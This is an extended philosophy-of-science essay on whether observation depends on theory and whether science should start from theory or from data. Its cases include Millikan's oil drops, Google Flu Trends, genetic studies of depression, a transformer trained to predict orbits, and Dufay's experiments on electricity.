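Lorentz and FitzGerald rescued the aether theory by proposing that objects shrink as they move through the aether. Their rescue illustrates a different problem, which philosophers associate with Duhem and W. V. Quine. A failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions together, so a determined defender can keep a favourite assumption by giving up another. This makes refutation less decisive than it looks, but it is not circularity, because the aether theory did not guarantee that its own predictions would succeed.

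Some cases come closer to real circularity. To study gravitational waves from colliding black holes, physicists use models based on Einstein's general relativity to extract the signal and infer the properties of the black holes, under conditions where nobody has tested the theory thoroughly. Treating the inferred black holes as confirmation of the models would be circular. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by the philosopher Elder, describes other checks that relativity could fail. Physicists can subtract the modelled signal and see whether the remainder looks like noise, or estimate the same properties separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal and compare the results.

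Expectations can also affect when scientists stop looking for errors. In *Experimental Questions*, Allan Franklin (1993) recounts how Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a quantity that relates the magnetism of electrons to their rotation. Their theory gave it the value 1, and they stopped looking for errors when their measurement agreed. Other physicists thought the quantity important enough to measure many more times, and they settled on a value that contradicted the theory. Results that nobody repeats don't get corrected this way, which is some reason to worry more about neglected results like Cox's than about famous ones.

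### From readings to facts

In 1988 James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena to explain why the theory under test often plays little part in handling the data. The melting of lead at about 327.5 degrees Celsius is a phenomenon, a stable fact that a theory of metals might explain. The readings from which a scientist infers it are data. They vary because each one also depends on the purity of the sample, the state of the thermometer and other factors, and no theory of metals predicts them individually. When the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded nerve activity, he had to discount the disturbance caused by his teacher, A. V. Hill, walking heavily up and down the stairs outside. Katz needed background knowledge to do that, but it was about vibrations rather than nerves.

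The distinction also helps to identify when theory does harm. On 16 April 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge on an oil drop while trying to show that electric charge comes in equal units. The apparatus was working well, and he wrote "Publish" beside the data. Then he calculated the charge, saw that it disagreed with his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He published neither the measurement nor a reason for leaving it out. Katz had a cause for discarding a jump in his trace, whereas Millikan apparently discarded the drop only because he did not like the result. Woodward nevertheless points out that Millikan's experiment as a whole could have contradicted his assumption of equal units, since making that assumption did not guarantee that the measured charges would fit it.

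Particle physicists now use blind analysis to try to remove the temptation to tune a result. They fix the rules for keeping and rejecting events before they know how those rules will affect the result. In one search for rare decays that Allan Franklin describes, the team analysed its data first without this precaution and later with it, and the results differed only slightly. Even in a blind analysis, the rules still depend on what the team thinks is worth keeping.

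### Microscopes that work differently

Scientists also gain confidence in an observation when instruments of different design agree. The philosopher Ian Hacking made this argument about microscopes in the early 1980s. A biologist who sees a pattern of dots in a cell may wonder whether the microscope produced it. If she sees the same pattern through an ordinary light microscope, a fluorescence microscope and an electron microscope, which form images by different physical processes, it would be a preposterous coincidence for all three to produce the same false dots. Hacking also noted that biologists kept trusting their images after Ernst Abbe changed the theory of the microscope in the nineteenth century by showing the importance of diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine details. Their trust had never rested on theory alone, because they could also stain a cell or inject fluid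 into it and watch the expected change.

In his 1993 essay, Allan Franklin considers the objection that we need theory to tell which microscopes are different. He answers that the argument still holds because different kinds of apparatus have different sources of error. I would set a stricter requirement, that the errors be independent. Suppose that each of two microscopes shows a false dot at a given place one time in a hundred. If the errors are independent, both will do so one time in ten thousand. If a stain in the specimen causes the false dot, a second microscope that views the same stained specimen adds no evidence that the dot is real.

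Hanson's book opens with such a dispute. One biologist looks at a dark clump in a cell and sees an organ, a Golgi body, while another sees debris from bad staining. More microscopes would not settle the dispute unless someone also prepared the cell in another way. Agreement between instruments is therefore a strong reply to the charge that theory produces the evidence, if researchers know enough about the instruments to rule out a shared source of error. When only one kind of instrument can detect something, they have to rely on other checks, such as whether the instrument reproduces effects they already know.

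### Different words for the same result

The points so far don't address Kuhn and Feyerabend's argument about meaning. Mass is constant in Newton's theory, but it grows with speed in the version of Einstein's theory they had in mind. If the two sides mean different things by "mass", they may seem to share no observation reports that could test both theories. Philosophers call such theories incommensurable. Kuhn wrote that the supporters of rival paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds".

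Allan Franklin answers with an experiment that he describes without the word "mass". An experimenter places a compressed spring between two balls, releases it and measures their speeds, repeating this with different balls until two fly apart at equal speeds. A follower of Newton will say that these two have equal mass and a follower of Einstein that they have equal rest mass, but both will pick the same pair. The experimenter then fires one of the balls at the other, which is at rest, so that they collide without losing energy, and measures the angle between their paths afterwards. Newton's mechanics predicts exactly 90 degrees and Einstein's predicts less.

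The size of the difference is easy to work out when the balls leave at equal speeds. According to relativity, the angle θ between them then satisfies

cos θ = (γ − 1)/(γ + 3), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and v is the speed of the incoming ball. At everyday speeds γ is almost exactly 1, so the cosine is almost 0 and the angle almost 90 degrees. At 87 per cent of the speed of light γ is about 2, the cosine is about 1/5 and the angle about 78 degrees. Physicists have done the experiment with protons, and the angle is less than 90 degrees. The two sides may describe the collision differently, but they agree on what each theory predicts and on what the protractor shows.

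The eighteenth-century chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier also agreed on observations while disagreeing about what they meant. Priestley believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and that he could measure how much of it a gas contained by mixing the gas with another over water and noting how far the water level changed. He taught Lavoisier this test. Even after Lavoisier came to believe that the change indicated oxygen, which Priestley thought did not exist, he went on reporting the same water levels.

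Even Feyerabend's account allows physicists to compare relativity with classical mechanics. He wrote that physicists who describe the relevant experiments in relativistic terms find that the results support relativity, while those who use classical terms find that the results undermine classical mechanics. If so, physicists reach the same verdict in either vocabulary.

Allan Franklin concludes that the philosophical problems of theory-ladenness have been solved and only practical ones remain. He has shown that scientists can test two theories against each other even when the theories' terms differ in meaning. But his scattering experiment is neutral between two particular theories, and one example cannot prove that such an experiment exists for every pair of rivals. Kuhn also claimed that scientists in different paradigms may disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving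 them, and measuring a scattering angle cannot settle those disagreements.

The theses about instruments and about the choice and processing of data are well supported, and so is a modest thesis about meaning. There is good evidence that expectations affect what people report from a brief or unclear view, but whether a scientist's theory changes what she sees when she can look properly is still disputed. The claims that observers with different theories are incommensurable and that no neutral test exists would need much stronger evidence than anyone has supplied. A neutral test can use an observation that depends on theory, as long as both sides accept the observation and neither side's theory guarantees it. Scientists found such observations in the cases that Kuhn made famous, phlogiston and relativity.

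## The case for letting data lead

Scientists can cope with the ways theory enters an observation, but that doesn't settle whether they should start from a theory or from the data. Francis Bacon gave the classic case for starting from data in *Novum Organum* (1620). He thought scholars jumped from a few observations to very general principles, then noticed whatever agreed with the principles and overlooked the rest. He illustrated this with an old story about a man who was shown portraits in a temple of people who had made vows to the gods and survived shipwreck. The man asked where the portraits were of those who had made vows and drowned.

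Bacon's remedy was to collect cases systematically before settling on a principle. To find out what heat is, he made tables of hot things, such as sunlight and flames, similar things that lack heat, such as moonlight, and things whose heat varies, such as an animal that grows warmer as it exercises. The tables let him rule out explanations. Heat cannot be the same as light, for example, because moonlight shines without warming and boiling water is hot without shining. He suggested that heat is a restless motion in the small parts of bodies, which is not far from the modern view. He offered this as a first attempt, reasoning that truth emerges sooner from error than from confusion.

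Unlike Popper's physics students, Bacon knew what he was supposed to observe, but he had no local theory until the tables were full. He compared people who only gather facts to ants and people who spin theories out of their own heads to spiders. He preferred the bee, which gathers material and then transforms it.

### "Correlation is enough"

Bacon wanted data to reach a theory, but Anderson (2008), in *The End of Theory*, thought that scientists no longer needed one. They had always needed a model of the mechanism, he argued, because a correlation might be a coincidence and the model gave them grounds for trusting it. Now that companies stored data by the petabyte (a million gigabytes), he wrote, "Correlation is enough". Scientists could give the numbers to large computers and let algorithms find the patterns.

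Anderson's main example was Google, which ranked web pages by statistics of the links pointing to them, without analysing what the pages meant. His best scientific case was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced the DNA of whole ecosystems, such as the microbes in a sample of seawater, instead of one organism at a time. Anderson admitted that Venter could say almost nothing about how the species he found look or live, but still thought Venter had advanced biology more than anyone else of his generation.

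Anderson also quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that all models are wrong "and increasingly you can succeed without them". The first half is a maxim of the statistician George Box, who had added that some models are useful. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denied making the statement Anderson quoted, called it silly and disagreed with it. *Wired*'s fact-checkers had sent him a similar sentence before publication, and he had replied with Box's original. Norvig's point was that if a model will be wrong anyway, a computer might as well learn one quickly from data instead of a person laboriously deriving it. According to Norvig, Anderson said later that summer that he "was going for a reaction".

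Norvig gave the example of a spelling corrector that learns from data but still relies on its designers' assumption that a typing error usually changes only a letter or two. But he thought Anderson had noticed something real. No short equation describes how people behave, but a computer with enough recorded cases can predict a new case from the most similar old ones.

In Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?*, the computer scientist Ed Felten agreed with Anderson that enough data can rule out coincidence, but argued that coincidence is not the main reason to distrust correlations. People also need to know what causes what. In his example, eating spinach might correlate with having strong muscles because some illness both weakens people and puts them off spinach.

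Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 have the illness and that spinach has no effect on strength. Of the 800 healthy people, half eat spinach, and 80 per cent are strong whether they eat it or not. Of the ill, 10 per cent eat spinach and 20 per cent are strong. Then 77 per cent of the spinach eaters are strong, against 61 per cent of everyone else. Data from a million such towns would make these percentages more precise but would not reveal the reason for the gap. A statistician could compare healthy people only with each other, but she would have to suspect that illness mattered and have a record of who was ill. Otherwise somebody has to run an experiment. Google also runs experiments, by showing different versions of a page to randomly chosen users.

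Felten's objection does not refute Anderson's claim for cases where people only want to predict and conditions stay the same. An insurer who wants to know which customers are strong can use spinach-eating as a clue without caring why the two are linked.

Other critics focused on the algorithms. Fernando Pereira (2008), a machine learning researcher, replied in a piece with the same title as Anderson's that algorithms without constraints would merely memorise the data, and that the methods Anderson admired in biology rely on statistical models of genomes and evolution. Venter's work supports this, since a computer has to assemble short fragments of DNA by matching their overlaps, and counting a sequence as a new species requires a rule about how much DNA can vary within a species. But Pereira went too far in requiring the constraints to come from scientific theories, because locally weighted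 regression assumes almost nothing about the subject being studied.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2008), in *Chris Anderson*, noted that particle physicists already handled petabytes and that theory seemed to matter more in their field as a result. He allowed that biology and the social sciences might differ but wanted an argument for it. He also described a benefit of more data that Anderson had missed. Scientists often assume that a relation is linear, or that errors follow a bell curve, only to keep the calculation manageable. With more data they can drop many of these assumptions and keep the ones that express what they know about the subject.

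Pigliucci (2009), in *The end of theory in science?*, objected that Venter had collected his data to answer a specific question, how many distinct species-level sequences the oceans contain, and that the data would remain a useless curiosity until someone used them to test hypotheses. Venter did have a question, though no local theory, but "useless" seems too strong. In 2004 his team reported that water from the Sargasso Sea contained more than 1.2 million previously unknown genes, and nobody had to predict that number beforehand. Hundreds of these genes resembled those for rhodopsins, proteins that some microbes use to draw energy from light. The team recognised the resemblance only because biologists already knew what a rhodopsin gene looks like, and that knowledge is more than a correlation between numbers.

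### Data before hypotheses in biology

The British biologists Kell and Oliver made a more careful case four years before Anderson, in *Here is the evidence, now what is the hypothesis?* (2004). They complained that reviewers still dismissed proposals that tested no hypothesis as fishing expeditions. By "hypothesis" they meant a local theory that yields a testable prediction. They described research as a cycle in which scientists deduce predictions from ideas, check them against data, and generalise from data to new ideas. They conceded that nothing is "completely value-free", since anyone who collects data at least believes the data will be worth having.

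Their main evidence was the number of genes biologists had missed. When laboratories sequenced whole genomes, about 40 per cent of the genes turned out to be new, even in organisms geneticists had studied for decades. Oliver had led the sequencing of a yeast chromosome, the first chromosome of any organism to be sequenced. He used to tell audiences that he "expected to find the unexpected", and the chromosome had about five times as many genes as classical genetics had found.

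This shows that a survey can find what a long series of targeted studies has missed, though Kell and Oliver did not blame hypotheses alone for the failure. Geneticists had looked for mutations with visible, yes-or-no effects, such as a yeast colony that fails to grow, and overlooked genes whose loss only slightly slowed growth. With better measurements, they might therefore have found some of the missing genes even if they had still started from hypotheses.

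According to The Scientist's *Hypothesis-Free?*, even sequencing projects have an implicit hypothesis, because biologists interpret the sequences by assuming that certain genes are related by evolution. That assumption is background theory, and Oliver could not have predicted from it how many genes he would find.

Their historical examples are uneven. They wrote that neither Charles Darwin nor Alfred Russel Wallace was testing a specific hypothesis when he began collecting specimens. But Henry Bates, who went to the Amazon with Wallace in 1848, later recalled that they had hoped to gather facts towards solving the problem of the origin of species. The chemist Erwin Chargaff is a better example. He measured the four bases that make up DNA's code to learn how species differ, and found that the amounts of adenine and thymine were nearly equal in every species, as were those of guanine and cytosine.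 He called such regularities "striking, but perhaps meaningless". They later helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out that the bases pair up inside the double helix. Chargaff's data came before the hypothesis, but the pattern's significance was unclear until Watson and Crick proposed their model.

By 2010 the argument was also about money. That year *Nature* printed a pair of essays on the sequencing of cancer genomes. Robert Weinberg, a cancer biologist, argued for putting hypotheses first. He thought the large projects had produced modest returns (several new cancer genes and a measure of how unstable tumour genomes are). He doubted whether one such project was worth 20 or 30 small laboratories with hypotheses to test, and he worried that talented young scientists would leave a field where they could not fund their own ideas. Todd Golub, who argued for putting data first, replied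 that broad surveys were taking cancer treatment in directions that molecular biologists could not have predicted.

Weinberg objected to the cost, which he expected to fall, and it did. Some findings that seemed modest have also proved more valuable. One of the genes on his list, IDH1, codes for an ordinary metabolic enzyme, and few people connected it with cancer before researchers sequenced thousands of genes in brain tumours in 2008. In 2024 American regulators approved vorasidenib, a drug against brain tumours with mutations in IDH1 or the related gene IDH2. The link between IDH1 and cancer is the sort of discovery Golub had in mind. Biologists still needed years of hypothesis-driven work on what the altered enzyme does before anyone could make the drug.

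Other defenders no longer promised understanding. Kelley and Scott (2008), in *The evolution of biology*, described bioinformatics, the computational study of biological data, as a shift from seeking simple, law-like explanations to engineering tools that predict. In a 2011 article, the mathematicians Domenico Napoletani and Daniele Struppa and the philosopher Marco Panza called such work "agnostic science". In their account, data analysts believe that a large and varied enough body of data about a phenomenon will answer most of the relevant questions about it, and they apply powerful mathematics to the data even when nothing in the mathematics corresponds to the phenomenon's structure. For instance, a program might classify tumours by a weighted vote among hundreds of crude rules, although no process in the cell resembles a vote.

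Agnostic science is easier to defend than Anderson's essay because it involves only the claim that people can forecast and solve problems without explanation, not that explanation is obsolete.

### Genes that theorists chose

The genetics of depression provides the best evidence for letting data lead, because researchers tried both approaches on the same question. Studies of twins suggest that genes account for a little over a third of the variation in people's liability to depression. Measuring genetic variants used to be expensive, so researchers picked a few candidate genes based on theories about the illness. Common antidepressants act on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, so an obvious candidate was the gene for the protein that takes serotonin back into the cell. This gene comes in a shorter and a longer version. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported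 that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the shorter version. Other scientists had cited this work more than 8,000 times by 2018. According to the 2022 review *Major Depressive Disorder*, researchers published more than 1,500 studies of variants in over 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results.

When measurement became cheap, geneticists could scan the whole genome without favouring any gene. In a genome-wide association study, they read a very large number of common variants in each participant and compare how often each variant occurs in people with and without an illness. They require very strong statistical evidence for each association because they test so many variants.

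In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested the old candidates on modern-sized data sets. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times between 1991 and 2016, and for 16 of these, the variant that had received most of the attention. They registered their main analyses in advance. Their data came from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers, and from a consortium that pooled studies of depression. They tested each variant against up to eight measures of depression, such as a lifetime diagnosis or the severity of current symptoms, with between 62,138 and 443,264 people depending on the measure. They also tested whether a variant mattered more in people who had suffered trauma or lived in poverty.

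They set a lenient standard, a p-value below 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrects for the number of variants but not for the number of measures. One variant of the 16 met it, on one measure, and each copy changed the symptom score by less than 2 per cent. The serotonin variant did not meet it, and neither did any combination of a variant with trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. (One of them, DRD2, did stand out in the consortium's data but not in UK Biobank.)

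Poor data cannot easily explain these results. Border and colleagues found in the same data that childhood trauma raised the odds of a lifetime diagnosis by about 65 per cent. In simulations, samples of this size would almost certainly have revealed any effect that an older study of 1,000 people could detect, even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random.

The genome-wide scans suggest why the older studies went wrong. In a scan of 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without, the strongest variant raised the odds of the illness by only 4.4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level of 0.05, a study would need about 34,100 people, half of them ill. The median study in a review of 103 papers on candidate genes and environment had 345. By the same arithmetic, a study of that size would detect the variant about 6 per cent of the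 time, barely more than the 5 per cent rate of false positives for a variant with no effect. In the same review, 96 per cent of new findings were statistically significant but only 27 per cent of attempts to replicate them were, which suggests that many negative results went unpublished.

The scans held up somewhat better. Border and colleagues checked the 16 strongest results from the consortium's scan in UK Biobank, and three met the lenient standard. They had expected between two and seven to do so, because the effects were so small.

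Theorists who chose these genes therefore did no better than chance. The scans had far larger samples and stricter standards than the earlier candidate-gene studies, so their lack of a hypothesis may not explain their success. A candidate-gene study with the same advantages would have been sound, and Border and colleagues ran one, naming their variants in advance and putting each to a test it could well have failed. The scans contributed a list of variants that nobody had theoretical reason to suspect.

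### Google Flu Trends

Google produced both Anderson's favourite success of the data-first approach and its most famous failure, a system for tracking flu. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates each week what share of visits to doctors are for flu-like illness, but its reports lag by a week or two. In 2009 Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described in *Nature* a system that used Google searches to estimate the same figure with a lag of about a day. They tested how well each of 50 million common searches tracked the CDC's past figures on its own, then combined the best 45. When they tested the system on a flu season they had not used to build it, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

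*The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014 by David Lazer and colleagues, explains what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual flu season. Google revised the system, but from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and early in 2013 its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues pointed out that Google's engineers had fitted 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points. Many searches rise in winter for reasons unrelated to illness, such as those about high school basketball, which the engineers had to remove by hand. Google also kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably led more people without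 flu to search for it.

The errors were also avoidable. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from the CDC's two-week-old figures had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google's system. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information.

The engineers tested the system on a season it had not seen, as a careful statistician would ask. But that season, like the others, came before swine flu and the changes to the search engine. A held-out test can't show how a system will handle changes that have not happened yet. Someone who knew why people search for flu could have predicted that a frightening news story would raise the estimate. So even people who care only about prediction have a practical reason to want an explanation.

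### Orbits without gravity

Anderson's critics often cited the history of astronomy. Working from Tycho Brahe's observations, Kepler found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is and takes 11.86 years to go round, and both 5.2³ and 11.86² are about 141. Kell and Oliver counted this as a discovery without a hypothesis. Kepler had preconceptions, since he was looking for musical harmonies in the heavens, but he found the exact powers by trying them on the data.

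Isaac Newton later derived the law. For a circular orbit, the sun's pull on a planet of mass m must equal the force that keeps it on the circle:

GMm/a² = 4π²ma/P², so P² = (4π²/GM) × a³

where M is the sun's mass and G is a constant of nature. The planet's mass cancels, which is why one law fits all the planets. With Jupiter's mass in place of the sun's, the same equation describes Jupiter's moons. For the physicist Sean Carroll (2008), in *What Good is a Theory?*, this is what Anderson would have science give up. He thought that hypotheses are the whole point of science, because theory is understanding.

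Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict each planet's next position. It predicted orbits accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point. A network that had learned to predict orbits using Newton's laws should have picked this up quickly, but the transformer's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its outputs, they found a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

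Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They randomly labelled each position 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few labelled games, and checked their answers on others. A network that relies on positions should usually give two games the same answer when they reach the same position, and often different answers when they do not. The researchers measured both, because a network that always answers 0 would pass the first check perfectly and fail the second. The networks did poorly, and tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which was all their original task required.

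The orbital data contained much of what the network missed. A planet's positions at three successive moments are enough to work out its acceleration, and so which way the force points and how it weakens with distance. The network could predict without doing this, so its training did not require it. Vafa and colleagues measured how the network behaved on new tasks rather than what it computed inside, and one family of simulations cannot show what every network will do. The result does not contradict Napoletani, Panza and Struppa, since they never claimed that agnostic science would produce a law. But it does count against the hope that a network will acquire the theory behind its data if it predicts well enough.

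More data did not seem to help, since the failure persisted with training sets of 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such networks divide their input. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributed the failure to the network's inductive biases, the assumptions by which a learning method prefers one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. This fits the view of Succi and Coveney, who wanted scientists to combine large data sets with theory instead of replacing one with the other (*Big data*, 2019).

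*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports mixed results for other scientific models. Sparse autoencoders applied to networks trained on protein sequences have found latents that match known features, such as the sites where a protein binds other molecules. Networks trained on gene activity in single cells have done worse. Their internal patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others, and they do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene. This is Felten's spinach problem again. Posner and colleagues conclude that designers must build a preference for reusable mechanisms into the training. They advocate this approach, but the single-cell results support their point that accurate prediction does not guarantee a causal model.

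### Who made the data

Anderson wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". Leonelli, who has studied how biologists share data, rejects this. In *Data-Centric Biology* (2016) she counts as data anything that researchers regard as potential evidence and can pass on to others, so the same photograph of a plant may be data for one purpose and not for another. Before a result can be shared, curators have to label it with terms from a shared vocabulary and record details such as the strain of the organism and the conditions of the experiment. The vocabulary reflects which processes biologists currently think are important. Leonelli has also argued that databases are far from complete, because they mostly hold results on popular organisms from laboratories that can afford to share them.

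A data set can also carry a doubtful theory in its labels. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) criticises researchers who describe their methods as free of theory and so hide the theory those methods rely on. Its main case is the revival of physiognomy, the belief that faces reveal character. A program that learns to pick out "criminals" from photographs depends on someone's decision about who counts as a criminal and on the assumption that faces indicate criminality, and more photographs would not correct an error in either.

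These arguments refute the claim that data are free of theory, and they explain part of what happened to Google's flu estimates. Google designed and changed its search engine to help and keep its users, not to count the sick. But the arguments do not show that people can find in a data set only what its makers had in mind. Leonelli herself stresses that packaged data can serve as evidence for claims that nobody had considered when the data were produced.

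UK Biobank illustrates both points. It recruited people between 2006 and 2010 for research on health in general, and Border and colleagues could use their answers and DNA to test a particular set of theories about depression. But the organisers had chosen a method that reads changes at single positions in the DNA, and the famous serotonin variant is a repeated stretch. Border and colleagues had to infer who carried it by using two smaller collections in which researchers had measured both kinds of variant. They estimated that the inference was right at least 92 per cent of the time.

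## Experiments that explore instead of testing a theory

In the 1990s, several historians and philosophers who studied laboratory work in detail described experimenters who knew what they were curious about and worked systematically, but had no theory to test. This fits neither Popper's view that experimenters should wait for a theorist's question nor Anderson's view that enough data makes the question unnecessary. Steinle (1997), a historian of science, called this practice exploratory experimentation in *Entering New Fields*. He thought it typical of periods when scientists have no theory ready for a subject, or even lack suitable concepts for it.

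He contrasted it with theory-driven experiments, which include more than tests of a theory. A physicist who measures a constant in an established theory isn't testing the theory, but she takes her question from it and builds her apparatus to answer that question. An exploratory experimenter needs apparatus that she can alter in many ways, so that unexpected results can appear.

### Dufay and the two electricities

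One of Steinle's cases is Charles Dufay, a chemist at the Paris Academy of Sciences. In the 1730s, "electricity" meant what we now call static electricity. A piece of amber or glass, when rubbed, attracts small things nearby. Since 1600, investigators had been adding to two lists, one of materials that behave this way and one of materials that do not.

Dufay tried every material he could get, including a great many from the garden's collections. Earlier writers had noticed that warmth and dryness help, so he made his samples as warm and dry as he could. Many materials that had been listed as non-electric became electric when he rubbed them. He concluded that anything one can rub becomes electric, except metals, and that everything, with the possible exception of a flame, can take up electricity from an electrified body. Electricity had been considered a peculiarity of certain substances,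 and Dufay showed that it was a general property of matter by pushing two known conditions to their extremes, without a theory of what electricity is.

Finding a rule for repulsion was harder. Some observers had reported that electrified bodies sometimes push things away, while others thought that other bodies nearby were pulling them. Dufay changed the surroundings repeatedly and the effect persisted. He could even keep a scrap of gold leaf floating above an electrified glass tube. To find out when bodies attract and when they repel, he varied how he electrified them and how strongly, their size and material, the distance between them, what they rested on and what stood near them. For a long time he had only a partial rule, that an electrified body attracts an unelectrified one, then repels it once the second body has taken up electricity from the first.

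Then Dufay brought other electrified objects close to the floating leaf. Glass repelled it, but copal, a hard resin, attracted it. This baffled him, so he tested many more materials, and each behaved either like glass or like resin. He proposed that there are two electricities. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract. The partial rule follows, because a body that takes up electricity from another takes up the same kind. Dufay said the new rule covered all his own experiments on attraction and repulsion, and other people's as well.

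Dufay could not have asked at the start which kind of electricity the gold leaf carried, because nobody yet had the idea that there were different kinds. He looked for a rule using the existing concept of electricity, failed to find one, and changed the concept. Popper could fairly reply that only someone with expectations can be baffled. Dufay assumed that electricity was one thing, and he wanted to know when it repels. But neither the assumption nor the interest suggested to him that the rubbed material might determine whether the leaf was attracted or repelled, and he did not design his experiments to test the assumption they overturned.

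Dufay concluded that a body's material alone determines which kind of electricity it acquires when rubbed, but later experimenters found that the kind also depends on what it is rubbed with. His two opposite kinds are now called positive and negative charge.

André-Marie Ampère worked in a similar way in 1820, after Hans Christian Ørsted had found that an electric current deflects a compass needle. Karaca (2016), in *A case study in experimental exploration*, quotes Steinle's list of what Ampère varied. He changed the battery's strength and polarity, used needles of different lengths and materials, and above all placed the needle over, under and to either side of the wire. He also mounted a needle so that the earth's magnetism could not turn it, and it settled at right angles to the wire. Steinle (2002), in *Challenging Established Concepts*, begins a study of this work with a remark by Ludwik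 Fleck, a microbiologist who wrote about how science develops. Fleck wrote in 1935 that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are.

The philosopher Richard Burian also wrote about exploratory experimentation in 1997, using the work of the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet as his example. Brachet wanted to know where in the cell the nucleic acids DNA and RNA occur and how their presence correlates with growth and development, and he did not rely on a hypothesis about what they do. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, points out that Steinle and Burian describe different methods. Steinle's experimenters varied one experimental setup in many ways to find a regularity, whereas Brachet's group studied the same substances with many techniques and checked each technique against the others.

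### From a hundred genes to eight hundred

Unlike Dufay, the yeast biologists whom Laura Franklin studied had both concepts and a good deal of theory. In 1981 Lynna Hereford and colleagues investigated histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, so it needs more histones at that stage, and biologists knew that it makes more. To explain the increase, Hereford's group considered whether the cell makes more histone messenger RNA at that stage or translates the same amount into protein faster.

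They took samples every few minutes from yeast cells going through the cell cycle together, and measured the histone messenger RNA with a Northern blot. Biologists do this by separating RNA by size in a gel and adding a labelled probe that sticks only to the RNA they want to measure. The amount of histone RNA rose and fell sharply, which supported the first explanation. Over about two decades, biologists used similar methods to find roughly 100 genes whose activity follows the cell cycle.

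In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues also took samples from yeast cells in step with one another, but measured nearly all the messenger RNA at once with microarrays. They made about 400,000 measurements. At one blot a day, the same work would take over a thousand years. They then used Fourier analysis to find the genes that keep time with the cell. In essence, it gives each gene the score

S = √( [Σ x(t) sin(2πt/T)]² + [Σ x(t) cos(2πt/T)]² )

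where x(t) is the gene's reading at time t, T is the length of one cell cycle, and the sums run over all the samples. A gene whose level stays flat or jumps about at random scores low. A gene that rises and falls once in each cycle scores high, whenever in the cycle it peaks. About 800 genes passed the threshold.

Both groups had background theory in Franklin's sense, including the knowledge that cells control some proteins by controlling the messenger RNA. This gave them reason to study messenger RNA levels, but no reason to favour one gene over another. Hereford's group also had a local theory about histones, based on evidence that the cell makes them at a certain stage. Together, the two theories suggested that histone messenger RNA might vary. Spellman's group had no such suspicion about any gene, and set out to produce a complete catalogue.

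Franklin compares their work to map-making. A cartographer can fill in a blank on the globe without any hypothesis about what is there, though she needs to know what coasts and rivers are. Dufay lacked the equivalent knowledge, and Franklin notes that Steinle's explorers differ from hers in this way. Spellman's survey added hundreds of names to a list but changed the biologists' concepts little.

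The background theory also affected the result in less obvious ways. The formula scores genes on how well they fit a pattern of one rise and fall per cycle, so a gene with two equal, evenly spaced peaks in each cycle would score zero. Spellman's group also chose the threshold using genes that earlier studies had already established as cycling, and the final list included about nine-tenths of them. The survey therefore depended on the older theory-directed work for its standard of what a cycling gene looks like.

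Later analysts agreed on many of the genes but not on the whole list. In 2001 Lue Ping Zhao, Ross Prentice and Linda Breeden applied a different statistical model to three sets of yeast measurements. They found 1,088 genes with a significant rhythm in at least one set, but only about 270 had one in at least two and could be called periodic with high confidence. Agreement between sets made in different ways matters a great deal because biologists have to arrest or sort cells to synchronize them, and a gene may respond to that treatment instead of to the cell cycle. In 2005 Ulrik de Lichtenberg and colleagues compared the methods themselves and found that most of the newer, more sophisticated ones did worse than the original analysis. The weaker methods considered the shape of a gene's curve but not the size of its swings. The 800 genes are therefore best treated as a good set of candidates,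 with some uncertainty about the borderline ones.

### When a guess saves work

Franklin attributes the change of method to efficiency. Bacon and Popper both asked which method leads to truth, but working scientists also want results quickly, without wasting experiments. She judges a method's efficiency by how fast it finds difference-makers, the factors that change the measured outcome.

Franklin calls an instrument narrow if it yields one measurement or a few per trial, as a thermometer or a Northern blot does. A wide instrument, such as a microarray, measures many features of a system at once or in very quick succession. An explorer with a narrow instrument has to choose what to measure, and most choices will show nothing. A hypothesis improves the odds. She compares it to the clue sheet in a scavenger hunt, where players could in principle find everything by searching the whole area,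 but don't have the time.

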